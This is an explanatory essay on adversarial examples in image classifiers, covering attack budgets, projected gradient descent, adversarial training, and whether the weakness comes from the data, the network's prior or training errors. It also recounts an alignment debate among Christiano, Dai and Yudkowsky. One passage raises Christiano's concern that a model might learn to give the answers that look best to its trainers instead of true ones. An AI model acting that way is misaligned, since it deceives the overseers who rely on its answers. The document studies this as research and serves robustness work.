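# Adversarial examples as evidence about neural network priors

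## What adversarial examples are and what is in dispute

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed so slightly that a person would still judge it the same way, but a trained model now gets it wrong. The models are mostly image classifiers, neural networks trained on labelled pictures to take in pixel values and return one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered and named the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a model mislabel an image, and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the changes they found were too small to see.

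Nobody has removed the weakness since. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined a standard network that labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. When an attacker can change each pixel value by about 3% of its range, the figure falls to 0%. One of the most robust networks they compared, which was built and trained to withstand such attacks, still labels 71.07% correctly. Researchers disagree about why the weakness exists. Some trace it to patterns in the images, some to the kind of function that networks tend to learn, and some to ordinary defects of particular trained models.

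### Definition and budget

A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines a successful adversarial perturbation for an image x with correct label y. A perturbation δ succeeds if it belongs to a set of allowed perturbations and the highest-scoring class for x + δ is not y. The allowed set is chosen so that y remains the correct label for every image those perturbations can produce, which requires human judgement. Redrawing a handwritten 3 until it is an 8 does not count as an attack, because the correct label has changed too.

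In practice, researchers don't ask people to label every perturbed image. They limit perturbations to a maximum size, the perturbation budget ε (epsilon), small enough that the correct label should stay the same. They measure size with either the L-infinity norm or the L2 norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

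RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, uses the usual budgets. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Croce and colleagues allow 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. For ImageNet they allow 4/255 in L-infinity. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight steps of brightness. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. An attacker with the L-infinity budget may shift all of them by 8/255 at once, a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. An attacker with the L2 budget may instead change a single value by 0.5. The two budgets therefore test robustness to different kinds of change, and both leave out rotations, colour shifts and many other changes that would not fool a person.

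A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so researchers run attacks and count the images the network still classifies correctly. This gives only an upper bound, since a better attack might cause more errors.

### How the standard attack works

The usual attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights. Training adjusts the weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability for the image x. The attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the same loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for projected gradient descent as the standard way to do this. For an L-infinity budget, it works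 as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells the attacker, for every pixel value, whether raising it would raise the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, ignoring how steep the slope is.
4. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the edge of the budget. This is the projection.
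5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

The method has "descent" in its name because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. Seven steps could change a pixel value by 14, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8. For an L2 budget, the attacker follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the whole perturbation if it is longer than ε.

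A search of this kind could get stuck at a poor solution, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but at nearly the same loss. This is decent evidence that gradient-based attacks will seldom do much better, though it does not rule out a rare, isolated perturbation that does more damage. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes this search for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed size limit from the search for the smallest perturbation that works, the problem Szegedy and colleagues had posed.

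### Adversarial training and transfer

At each step of adversarial training, the trainer attacks the current network, replaces the training images with their perturbed versions, keeps the correct labels and updates the weights. Formally, the trainer looks for the weights θ that minimise the average, over the data, of the maximum loss L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed perturbations δ.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used an early version of adversarial training with a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by the full budget at once. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this training cut a network's error under the attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large budgets, networks trained only against the one-step attack overfit to its narrow range of perturbations and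 still fail against projected gradient descent, a stronger attack. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against projected gradient descent, and it classified 87.3% of ordinary images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same architecture reaches 95.2% on ordinary images with normal training, so training for resistance lowered that accuracy by about eight points.

Transfer is the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues observed it between networks with different architectures and between networks trained on different subsets of the data. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep network and tested them on a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that overfitting could not readily explain this agreement, since there is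 no obvious reason for separately overfitted models to make the same mistakes. Adversarial training reduces transfer but does not eliminate it. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 86.0% of adversarial examples made for a normally trained copy, 64.2% of those made for an independent, adversarially trained copy, and 50.0% of those made for the network itself.

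### The linear argument

The first explanations attributed adversarial examples to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that even a model that only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results is vulnerable if it has enough inputs.

Suppose the score is w · x, with weights w. A perturbation η changes it by w · η. If an L-infinity budget limits the change in each input to ε, the attacker can raise the score most by adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative one. Every term in w · η is then positive, so the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n inputs and weights of equal size m, the increase is εmn.

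For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072 and ε is 8/255, so the score shifts by about 96m. If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the terms cancel and the typical shift is εm√n, or about 1.7m, some 55 times smaller. This is why random noise of the same size does so little. If the pixel values were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score would vary from one image to the next by roughly 16m. Real pixels are far from independent, but the comparison shows how a change that is tiny at each pixel can far exceed the ordinary variation in the score.

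The experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues are consistent with the linear explanation. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error under the one-step attack with a budget of 0.25. Training a deep network on images with random noise gave it almost no protection, and its error under the attack stayed between 86% and 90%. In 2016 Tanay and Griffin described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted" in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*.

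The linear explanation is weakest when extended from linear models to deep ones. Many deep networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the space of images into regions and compute a different linear function in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the straight path between them crosses many others. The direction of the one-step attack also tends to cross more regions over the same distance than a random direction does. This rules out the literal assumption that the network is linear around the image, but the slopes in neighbouring regions may still be similar enough for thousands of small effects to add up.

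Even for a purely linear model, the argument is incomplete. How much a perturbation changes the output depends on the weights, and the argument does not explain why training arrives at those weights rather than others that would fit the same examples.

### Many functions fit the same data

Training data never determine a single function. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while the number of possible images of that size and format has about 7,400 digits. The labels specify the right answer only for the training images, leaving it open even for images almost identical to them. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a large enough network can represent functions that resist adversarial perturbation, but standard training does not require the network to learn one.

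The function a learner ends up with must therefore depend on something other than the data. It depends on the learner's prior, which is its preference among functions that fit the training data equally well. Much of the literature calls this inductive bias. Every learner has a prior, whether or not anyone designed it.

A toy case shows where a prior comes from. A model multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results, and the only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and target 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit this example perfectly, so the pair the learner finds depends on how the learner is set up.

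| Learner | Final weights | Largest shift under an L-infinity budget ε |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, starting from zero | 1 and 2 | 3ε |
| Same, but starting from 3 and 0 | 3.4 and 0.8 | 4.2ε |
| Starting from zero, but changing only the weight with the steepest slope | 0 and 2.5 | 2.5ε |
| Gradient descent with the two weights forced to be equal | 1.67 and 1.67 | 3.3ε |

All four learners have zero training error, but an attacker can change the outputs of some more than others. The second row differs from the first in its initialisation, the weights from which training starts. The third differs in the training algorithm. The part of a prior that comes from the algorithm, with no explicit penalty on the weights, is called implicit bias. The fourth row differs in architecture, the form of the function; convolutional networks impose a similar constraint by applying the same small filter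 at every position in an image. In a real network these sources interact, because the solutions gradient descent tends to find depend on the architecture and the starting point.

Some early results bear on the sources separately. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve networks that differed only in their random seeds, and the ensemble still erred on 91.1% of the examples made to fool it. The choice of seed is therefore unlikely to be the cause, although the experiment did not vary other aspects of initialisation, such as the size of the starting weights. Architecture did make a difference. A standard deep network was wrong on 89.4% of adversarial digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only near a stored point, was wrong on 55.4%, with an average confidence of 1.2% in its mistakes, but it generalised poorly.

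### Three accounts

According to the data account, which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) put forward in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, datasets contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary images but that an allowed perturbation can reverse. A network trained only for accuracy uses these features like any other predictive pattern, and an attacker exploits that reliance. According to the prior account, adversarial examples arise because networks tend to learn functions that people would not choose from the same data, so a learner with a different prior could be far less vulnerable after training on the same images. The error account attributes adversarial examples to flaws in a particular trained model, caused by limited data, overfitting or label noise. If it is correct, the vulnerability should shrink as data and training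 improve.

More than one account can be true. Ilyas and colleagues allowed that adversarial examples may also have causes other than non-robust features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that exploit such features from "adversarial bugs" that do not. Other accounts describe the shape of the learned function but not its cause. For instance, Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class vary along about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of that class vary along about 10. Almost any image then lies close to the region of every class. This geometry could come from the data, the prior or a shortage of training examples.

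Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers, and a large part of it comes from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Images suit this research because small changes are easy to measure in pixel values. Changing one word of a sentence can reverse its meaning, so separate experiments are needed to show whether results obtained by limiting pixel changes also hold for language models.

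## The argument that the prior is at fault

According to the prior account, neural networks have a bad prior, and adversarial examples are one result. Having a prior is not itself a defect, since every learner has one.

1. The training images leave open how to label the images close to them.
2. The learner's prior decides whatever the training images leave open.
3. Some functions fit the training images just as well and also give an image and its slightly perturbed versions the same label, as a person would.
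4. Networks trained in the usual way end up with functions that do not.
5. Networks therefore favour functions that people would not choose from the same images, and this makes them vulnerable.

Almost everyone accepts that many functions fit the training images and that ordinary networks are vulnerable. The weak point is the assumption that a robust function fits the same images equally well. If no such function exists, a better prior could not make networks robust without worsening the fit. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, notes that gradient methods tend to learn non-robust networks even when robust ones exist, and suggests viewing this as a consequence of implicit bias. *Feature Averaging* (2024) gives a theoretical example. The evidence for photographs is weaker. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows that an architecture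 can represent a more robust function than ordinary training finds, but that network was also less accurate on ordinary images.

### Christiano's "wrong" prior

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), argued in 2020 that fitting a neural network to data implicitly uses the "wrong" prior. By "prior" he meant roughly the network's inductive biases, according to *notes on learning the prior*, a later exposition. Depending on the training method, the result may be the network with the smallest L2 norm, the one that gradient descent finds most easily, or the one that works best when some of its units are randomly switched off. Christiano saw no reason to expect any of these to match what a thoughtful person would believe after studying the same data.

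He said that networks need more data than they would with a better prior, and that they generalise in ways people do not endorse. Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, illustrated the second problem with dog breeds. If every husky in the training photographs stands on snow, a network may learn to recognise huskies by the snow. The photographs also fit a rule based on the dog itself, and a person favours that rule only because of background knowledge that a dog does not change breed when it walks onto grass.

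Christiano's main worry was about questions whose answers people cannot check. A model could learn to give the true answer, or the answer that would look best to the people training it. Both policies do equally well on every question that people can check. As *notes on learning the prior* reconstructs the argument, the second policy may be simpler, in which case a learner biased towards simple functions would favour it. This argument has the same structure as the one about adversarial examples, but neither case is evidence for the other. A network could use fine detail in photographs without tending to tell people what they want to hear.

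The remedy he proposed in *Learning the prior* (2020) shows how far his argument reaches. Let D be a set of labelled examples and D* a set of different cases that need labels, such as past forecasts and questions about the future. Normally a network trained on D would carry its lessons over to D*, with its own prior filling the gaps. Christiano wanted human judgement to fill them. His method looks for a body of background assumptions Z that people find plausible and that, when they take it as given, lets them predict the labels in D. In symbols, Z should maximise

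log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z),

where the sum runs over the examples in D, and people supply both the prior and the predictions. People then use Z to label a random sample of D*, and a network learns to imitate those labels on the rest of D*.

A commenter asked whether the strange prior would reappear one step later, in the network that does the imitating. Christiano answered that this network only has to generalise from a random sample to other cases from the same pool, and that "Neural nets are fine in that regime." When others pressed him, he conceded that this guarantees only good average performance and that failures too rare to appear in training would need a separate solution.

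Another commenter asked whether an image classifier trained by Christiano's method, on a dataset split at random into D and D*, would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. Christiano said it would. His method distils human judgements into a network, and existing ImageNet classifiers already do that, so the new classifier would be vulnerable "for the same reason".

That answer separates two problems that the phrase "wrong prior" tends to merge. Christiano's method would replace the prior a learner uses to generalise from one kind of data to another. It would not change the network's prior over images a few steps of brightness away from a training image, which is where adversarial examples lie. He described his aim as reducing the larger problem to a robustness problem that some generalised form of adversarial training might solve. His essays therefore support the general claim that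 networks and people have different priors, but they don't offer adversarial examples as proof.

### Wei Dai's two inferences

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, argued from adversarial examples in a 2024 online discussion. He gave two signs that networks do not, by default, learn what people want them to learn.

The first piece of evidence is that networks put too much emphasis on high-frequency features, meaning fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next, rather than low-frequency features such as an object's overall shape. Dai took this to suggest an inductive bias unlike the human one. But the account that blames the data predicts the same emphasis, since a learner with no built-in preference for fine detail will still use it if it helps predict the labels. People also learn to see from different data, because they grow up with moving, three-dimensional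 scenes, while image classifiers get labelled still pictures. Separating a bias in the learner from a pattern in the pictures requires experiments that hold one fixed and vary the other. A reply to Dai also claimed that the emphasis fades in large models.

Dai's second sign is how networks handle contradictory evidence. An adversarial photograph of a cat may keep the cat's overall shape while its fine detail matches that of trucks. A sensible observer who noticed both might be unsure, but a network will often answer "truck" with great confidence.

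This is better evidence about the prior. In ordinary photographs, shape and detail nearly always agree, so the training images give the network almost no guidance on which to trust when the two conflict. Its confidence in such cases must come largely from how it extrapolates. Experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues support this, since their standard deep network was far more confident in its adversarial mistakes than a radial basis function network trained on the same digits. The attack explains part of the effect, because an attacker who maximises the loss is searching for confident mistakes, but it does not explain why those mistakes lie so close to ordinary images.

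One respondent objected that an image classifier shouldn't be expected to detect a conflict, because it has only raw perception and no loop for reviewing and correcting a first impression. If so, people may differ from networks more in how they process a first impression than in the impression itself. This difference is still part of the prior in the broad sense, which includes architecture, but changing the optimiser would not remove it.

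Dai also doubted that adversarial training solves the underlying problem. His impression was that it treats symptoms, by making a network rely less on certain features, and leaves the network open to attacks that its trainers did not foresee. As a small example, networks trained on one-step attacks fail against projected gradient descent, but this does not show that training against a wider range of attacks must also fail.

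### Yudkowsky's squiggles and Christiano's reply

The 2024 discussion revived an older disagreement. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised Christiano's plans for building safe AI from systems trained by gradient descent. He predicted that such training would produce "weird squiggles" in the learned function. The function would match people's intentions on most inputs but fail on some that look typical. He cited adversarial examples as squiggles that people had already found. He thought no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them, and he did not expect anyone to develop a competitive form of supervised learning without them before researchers were trying to build artificial general intelligence.

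Christiano replied that he did not really know what Yudkowsky meant by squiggles, and offered a more ordinary explanation. Classifying every perturbed version of an image correctly is harder than classifying most images correctly, so the smallest network that can do it is larger, and a larger network needs more data. He guessed that with enough capacity and data, adversarial training would probably produce a network that resists adversarial perturbations. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

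Christiano's 2018 answer is consistent with his complaint about priors two years later. Adversarial training supplies perturbed images with correct labels, so the data determine labels that were previously left to the prior. Enough such data can compensate for a bad prior, but as he noted in 2020, the network needs far more data than a learner with a better prior would.

The results since then favour neither man outright. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 25 percentage points, at essentially the same perturbation budget, between the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues and one of the most robust networks of 2026. The attacks used to measure the two were not identical, but a gain of that size would be expected if Christiano's explanation is correct. The newer network still fails on more than a quarter of the images, however. Yudkowsky's prediction is harder to test than Christiano's,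 because it concerns squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find, and no benchmark with a fixed perturbation budget measures that.

### Two classifiers that fit the same data

A small calculation shows what it means to blame the prior. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let every input be

x = y · (1, 0.05, 0.05, ..., 0.05),

with one large coordinate followed by 3,000 small ones. The only inputs are this list of numbers and its negative. Every coordinate reveals the label perfectly. A linear classifier computes the score w · x and returns its sign. Many choices of the weights w are correct on both inputs.

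One prior selects the weights with the smallest L2 norm that give a score of exactly 1 when y is +1 (and so −1 when y is −1). Another selects the weights with the smallest L1 norm, the sum of their absolute values, under the same condition.

The minimum-L2 weights are proportional to the coordinates. The squared coordinates add up to 1 + 3,000 × 0.0025 = 8.5, so the first weight is 1/8.5, or about 0.118, and each small coordinate has a weight of 0.05/8.5, or about 0.0059. Together the small coordinates supply 88% of the score. The minimum-L1 solution puts all its weight on the first coordinate, because a unit of weight raises the score by 1 there and by 0.05 on any other coordinate.

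An L-infinity attacker with budget ε can change a linear classifier's score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For the minimum-L2 classifier, that sum is 151/8.5, or about 17.8, so the label flips at a budget of 1/17.8, or about 0.056. For the minimum-L1 classifier, the sum is 1, so the label flips only at a budget of 1. An L2 attacker can change the score by at most ε times the L2 norm of the weights, so the label flips at a budget of 2.92 for the minimum-L2 classifier and 1 for the minimum-L1 classifier.

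| Classifier | Flips at an L-infinity change of | Flips at an L2 change of |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum L2 norm | 0.056 | 2.92 |
| Minimum L1 norm | 1 | 1 |
| Either one, without the small coordinates | 1 | 1 |

Both priors arise naturally from training algorithms. In this example, gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero always changes them in proportion to the coordinates, so it ends with the same relative weights as the minimum-L2 classifier. An algorithm that changes only the weight with the steepest slope picks the first coordinate every time and ends with the minimum-L1 classifier. Extending these results to more general data and to deep networks requires theorems.

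The minimum-L2 classifier also shows Dai's second sign. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, an attacker can lower the first coordinate of a positive input from 1 to 0.9 and change every small coordinate from 0.05 to −0.05. The score then falls from 1 to −0.78, so the classifier is almost as confident in the wrong label as it was in the right one. The minimum-L1 classifier still gives the right label, with a score of 0.9. Its prior makes it more robust to this attack, but it is also confident despite the conflict between the first coordinate and the small ones, because 3,000 of its 3,001 weights are zero.

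### What the example implies

Deleting the small coordinates removes the vulnerability whichever prior the learner has, and replacing the L2 prior with the L1 prior removes it with the data unchanged. The data and the prior are both necessary causes of the minimum-L2 classifier's weakness, so it makes no sense to ask which one is the real cause. The data account is true of the example because the small coordinates are useful features that a change of slightly more than 0.05 reverses. The prior account is also true. The error account is false because the example has no label noise, neither classifier errs on ordinary inputs, and more training data could only repeat the two inputs already there.

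In the example, the first coordinate is a robust feature that predicts the label perfectly, so a learner can ignore everything else without losing accuracy. If that coordinate had the wrong sign in 5% of new inputs, the minimum-L1 classifier would be wrong on those inputs, while the minimum-L2 classifier would still be right on all inputs, because the small coordinates would outweigh the faulty one. Robust features in real photographs may be similarly unreliable, in which case a prior that favours them will lower accuracy. The lower accuracy of adversarially trained networks is consistent with this, though it could also arise because adversarial training needs more data than the networks were given.

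The example also shows that a prior can be called wrong only relative to a stated standard. The L1 prior is better by a factor of almost 18 against L-infinity attacks, while the L2 prior is better by a factor of almost 3 against L2 attacks. Which features count as fragile also depends on the attacker's budget. The small coordinates are fragile against an L-infinity attacker but jointly more robust than the large coordinate against an L2 attacker, since reversing all 3,000 takes a change of more than 2.74 in Euclidean length and reversing the large one takes only a little more than 1. Ilyas and colleagues make a related point within the data account when they trace vulnerability to a mismatch between the notion of robustness people specify and the geometry of the data.

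Christiano's standard was what people would believe on reflection, and Dai also compared networks with people. Both standards suit images, because human judgement defines the correct label. But neither can be reduced to a mathematical norm, and a prior chosen to resist L-infinity attacks doesn't have to resemble the human prior.

### What each account predicts

With real networks, researchers can change the architecture, the data or the training algorithm while holding the other two fixed. Theory already suggests that architecture can matter. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* links the robustness of a trained two-layer network to its activation function, the non-linear rule each unit applies to its input.

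The error account, which *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) attributes to Preetum Nakkiran, needs a finer test, because more data should reduce one of its proposed causes, overfitting, but not necessarily the harm from another, label noise. A network that fits every training label exactly also fits the wrong ones, and a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) conjectures that networks' inductive biases make them less robust when they fit noisy labels. If so, the prior also contributes to the problem, and cleaner labels and a different prior could both help.

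The table gives the predictions of each account in its pure form, for networks of similar accuracy. A mixture of causes would blur them.

| Change | Data account | Prior account | Error account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different architecture, same data | Networks stay vulnerable as long as they can use the same non-robust features, and adversarial examples transfer between them | Vulnerability changes with the functions that the architecture favours | Vulnerability changes only if the architecture overfits more or less |
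| Different data, same learner | Removing non-robust features makes ordinary training produce robust networks; more images of the same kind do not | Vulnerability falls if the new data rule out the fragile functions that the learner favours | More images and cleaner labels reduce vulnerability, even if non-robust features remain |
| Different training algorithm, same data and architecture | Little changes as long as the algorithm rewards only accuracy | Vulnerability can change greatly even though the fit to the training data does not | Vulnerability falls if the algorithm reduces overfitting or avoids fitting wrong labels |

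## Training on mislabelled adversarial images

Ilyas and colleagues tested the data account by changing the training images while keeping the learner the same. In the simplest version of their best-known experiment, which has two classes, an experimenter perturbs every dog photograph until an ordinary network labels it "cat" and every cat photograph until the network labels it "dog", then swaps the labels to match. To a person, every label in the resulting training set is wrong. The experimenter then trains a new network on these images and tests it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the perturbations were meaningless, the new network would learn only to call dogs cats and cats dogs, and would get almost every test image wrong. In *Are All Features Created Equal?*, a lecture on this work, Mądry reports that it gets 78% right on the dogs and cats of CIFAR-10.

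The data account explains this by saying that the perturbations carry real information about dogs and cats, which people do not see.

### A task in which accuracy requires fragile features

The idea goes back to an artificial task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The task resembles the earlier example with one large coordinate and 3,000 small ones, but with noise.

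The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. Suppose d is 3,000 and η is 3/√d, or about 0.055. A single weak feature has the right sign about 52% of the time. But averaging all 3,000 largely cancels the noise. The average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time, so it predicts the label better than the strong feature does.

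An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 2η, about 0.11, can shift every weak feature by 2η towards the other class. The weak features then have the same distribution as they would under the opposite label, and their average predicts the wrong class 99.9% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier escapes this problem. Any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

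δ · p / (1 − p)

against this attacker. To see why, take an input with label +1 whose strong feature is right. After the attack, it is indistinguishable from an ordinary input with label −1 whose strong feature is wrong. Inputs of that kind are rare, but a highly accurate classifier must get most of them right, which means trusting the weak features over the strong one. It therefore labels the attacked input −1. With p at 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both.

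More training data cannot help, because the bound applies even to the most accurate classifier possible. The error account is therefore false for this task. The prior account is also false here, because it requires a robust function that fits the data as well as the fragile one, and none exists. Adversarial examples transfer in this task because classifiers trained on separate samples all come to rely on the same weak features, so the same shift makes them all misclassify.

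Experiments have to settle whether photographs resemble this task. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when they had few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits, but reduced it when they used the whole dataset. If the loss of accuracy came only from a shortage of images, it should shrink as the training set grows, but it grew over the sizes they tried. They also trained an ordinary linear classifier on digits using only the pixels that correlate well with the label. It was robust without any adversarial training, and adding the less correlated pixels made it more accurate but less robust.

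### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues turned the distinction between strong and weak features into general definitions. A feature is any function f that takes an image and returns a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With labels of +1 and −1, and E for the average over the data:

- A feature is useful if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, so that it correlates with the label.
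- A feature is robustly useful if E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where the minimum is over all allowed perturbations δ. It still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation of each image.
- A useful, non-robust feature meets the condition for usefulness, with ρ clearly above zero, but is not robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

Applied to the task of Tsipras and colleagues, with the numbers above, the definitions give these values.

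| Feature | Correlation with the label | After the worst change of 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| One weak feature | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Average of 3,000 weak features | 0.95 | −0.95 |

In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and returns the sign of the total. In a deep network, the features are the outputs of the last layer before the final scores. In ordinary training, a feature's usefulness depends only on its correlation with the label, and Ilyas and colleagues assume that the classifier will use any useful feature available to it. The prior can therefore affect only which features are available.

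The definitions do not say what a useful, non-robust feature of a photograph looks like. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for some among linear features that distinguish trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. A linear feature multiplies the pixel values by a list of weights a and adds up the results. Its correlation with the label under attack is

E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖\* / ‖a‖_Σ.

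Here ‖a‖\* is how far the attacker can move the weighted sum per unit of budget, and ‖a‖_Σ is how much the sum varies from one image to the next. A feature is fragile when the attacker can easily move it further than it naturally varies. Goh computed both terms for the main directions in which the images vary, from broad patterns to fine detail. The fine-detail directions were less robust but also less useful, and no single direction was both useful and fragile.

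Goh then built such features in two ways. The first adds up many fragile directions, each with the sign that matches its slight correlation with the label. The sum is useful but still fragile, like the average of the weak features in the artificial task. This is closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

The second construction mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Suppose one input has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the label. Another has a standard deviation of only 0.01 and is unrelated to the label. The first input plus 30 times the second, rescaled to variance 1, has a correlation of 0.77 with the label. But an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.1 can shift this mixture by almost 2.9, mostly through the useless input, and lower the correlation to about −2.1. (The value can fall below −1 because the perturbed feature no longer has variance 1.) The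 mixture therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature, even though all its information about the label comes from a robust one. Goh treats this as a flaw in the definition.

### Filtering a dataset through a network

If non-robust features in the data cause the vulnerability, ordinary training on data without them should produce a robust network. Nobody can list a photograph's features and delete some of them, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter out the non-robust ones. For each training image x, they did the following.

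1. Record the network's last-layer features for x.
2. Start from another training image, chosen at random without regard to the label of x.
3. Change the starting image by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, until the network's features for it are close to those it had for x.
4. Give the result the label of x.

The new image should match x in the features that the robust network uses. Its other features come mainly from the random starting image, so they should not help predict the label. These images make up the "robust" dataset. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network instead of the robust one, which gave a "non-robust" dataset. In another variant, they started from random noise.

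They then trained new networks on each dataset in the ordinary way and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images, with L2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
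| Ordinary, robust dataset started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset started from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from about 4% to 48%. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps of projected gradient descent and a different attack loss, never lowered that accuracy by more than two points. Networks with a different architecture from the filter gave the same results, so the images do not simply encode the filter's weights. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects, but plotted the accuracies instead of tabulating them.

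This result is a partial success for the data account. At the larger budget, the network trained on the robust dataset had less than a third of the filter's robust accuracy. Part of the gap is because the filtered images differ from real ones. At the smaller budget, the network trained on the noise-started images scored 77.33% on its own training images, 62.49% on new images filtered the same way, and 48.27% on ordinary test images.

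The result also makes a pure form of the error account hard to defend, since the robust dataset has as many images as the original but contains less information. It does not separate the data account from the prior account, because removing fragile patterns from the images would help a learner biased towards those patterns as much as one that used any predictive pattern.

### Random and fixed target classes

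For the mislabelled datasets, Ilyas and colleagues tried to leave only non-robust features pointing to the assigned label. They trained an ordinary network and chose a target class t for each training image. They then perturbed the image towards t with 100 steps of gradient descent, limiting the perturbation's L2 norm to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet. They labelled the perturbed images with their target classes and trained a new network on them.

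The experiment has two versions. In the random-target version, each image gets a target drawn at random from all the classes. In the fixed-target version, the target is the class after the true one on the list, so all images of one class receive the same wrong label. The table gives the accuracy of the new networks on ordinary test images with correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
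|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The networks also beat guessing on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, scoring 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed ones, so the result does not depend on peculiarities of the usual test images. Ilyas and colleagues report no robust accuracy for these networks.

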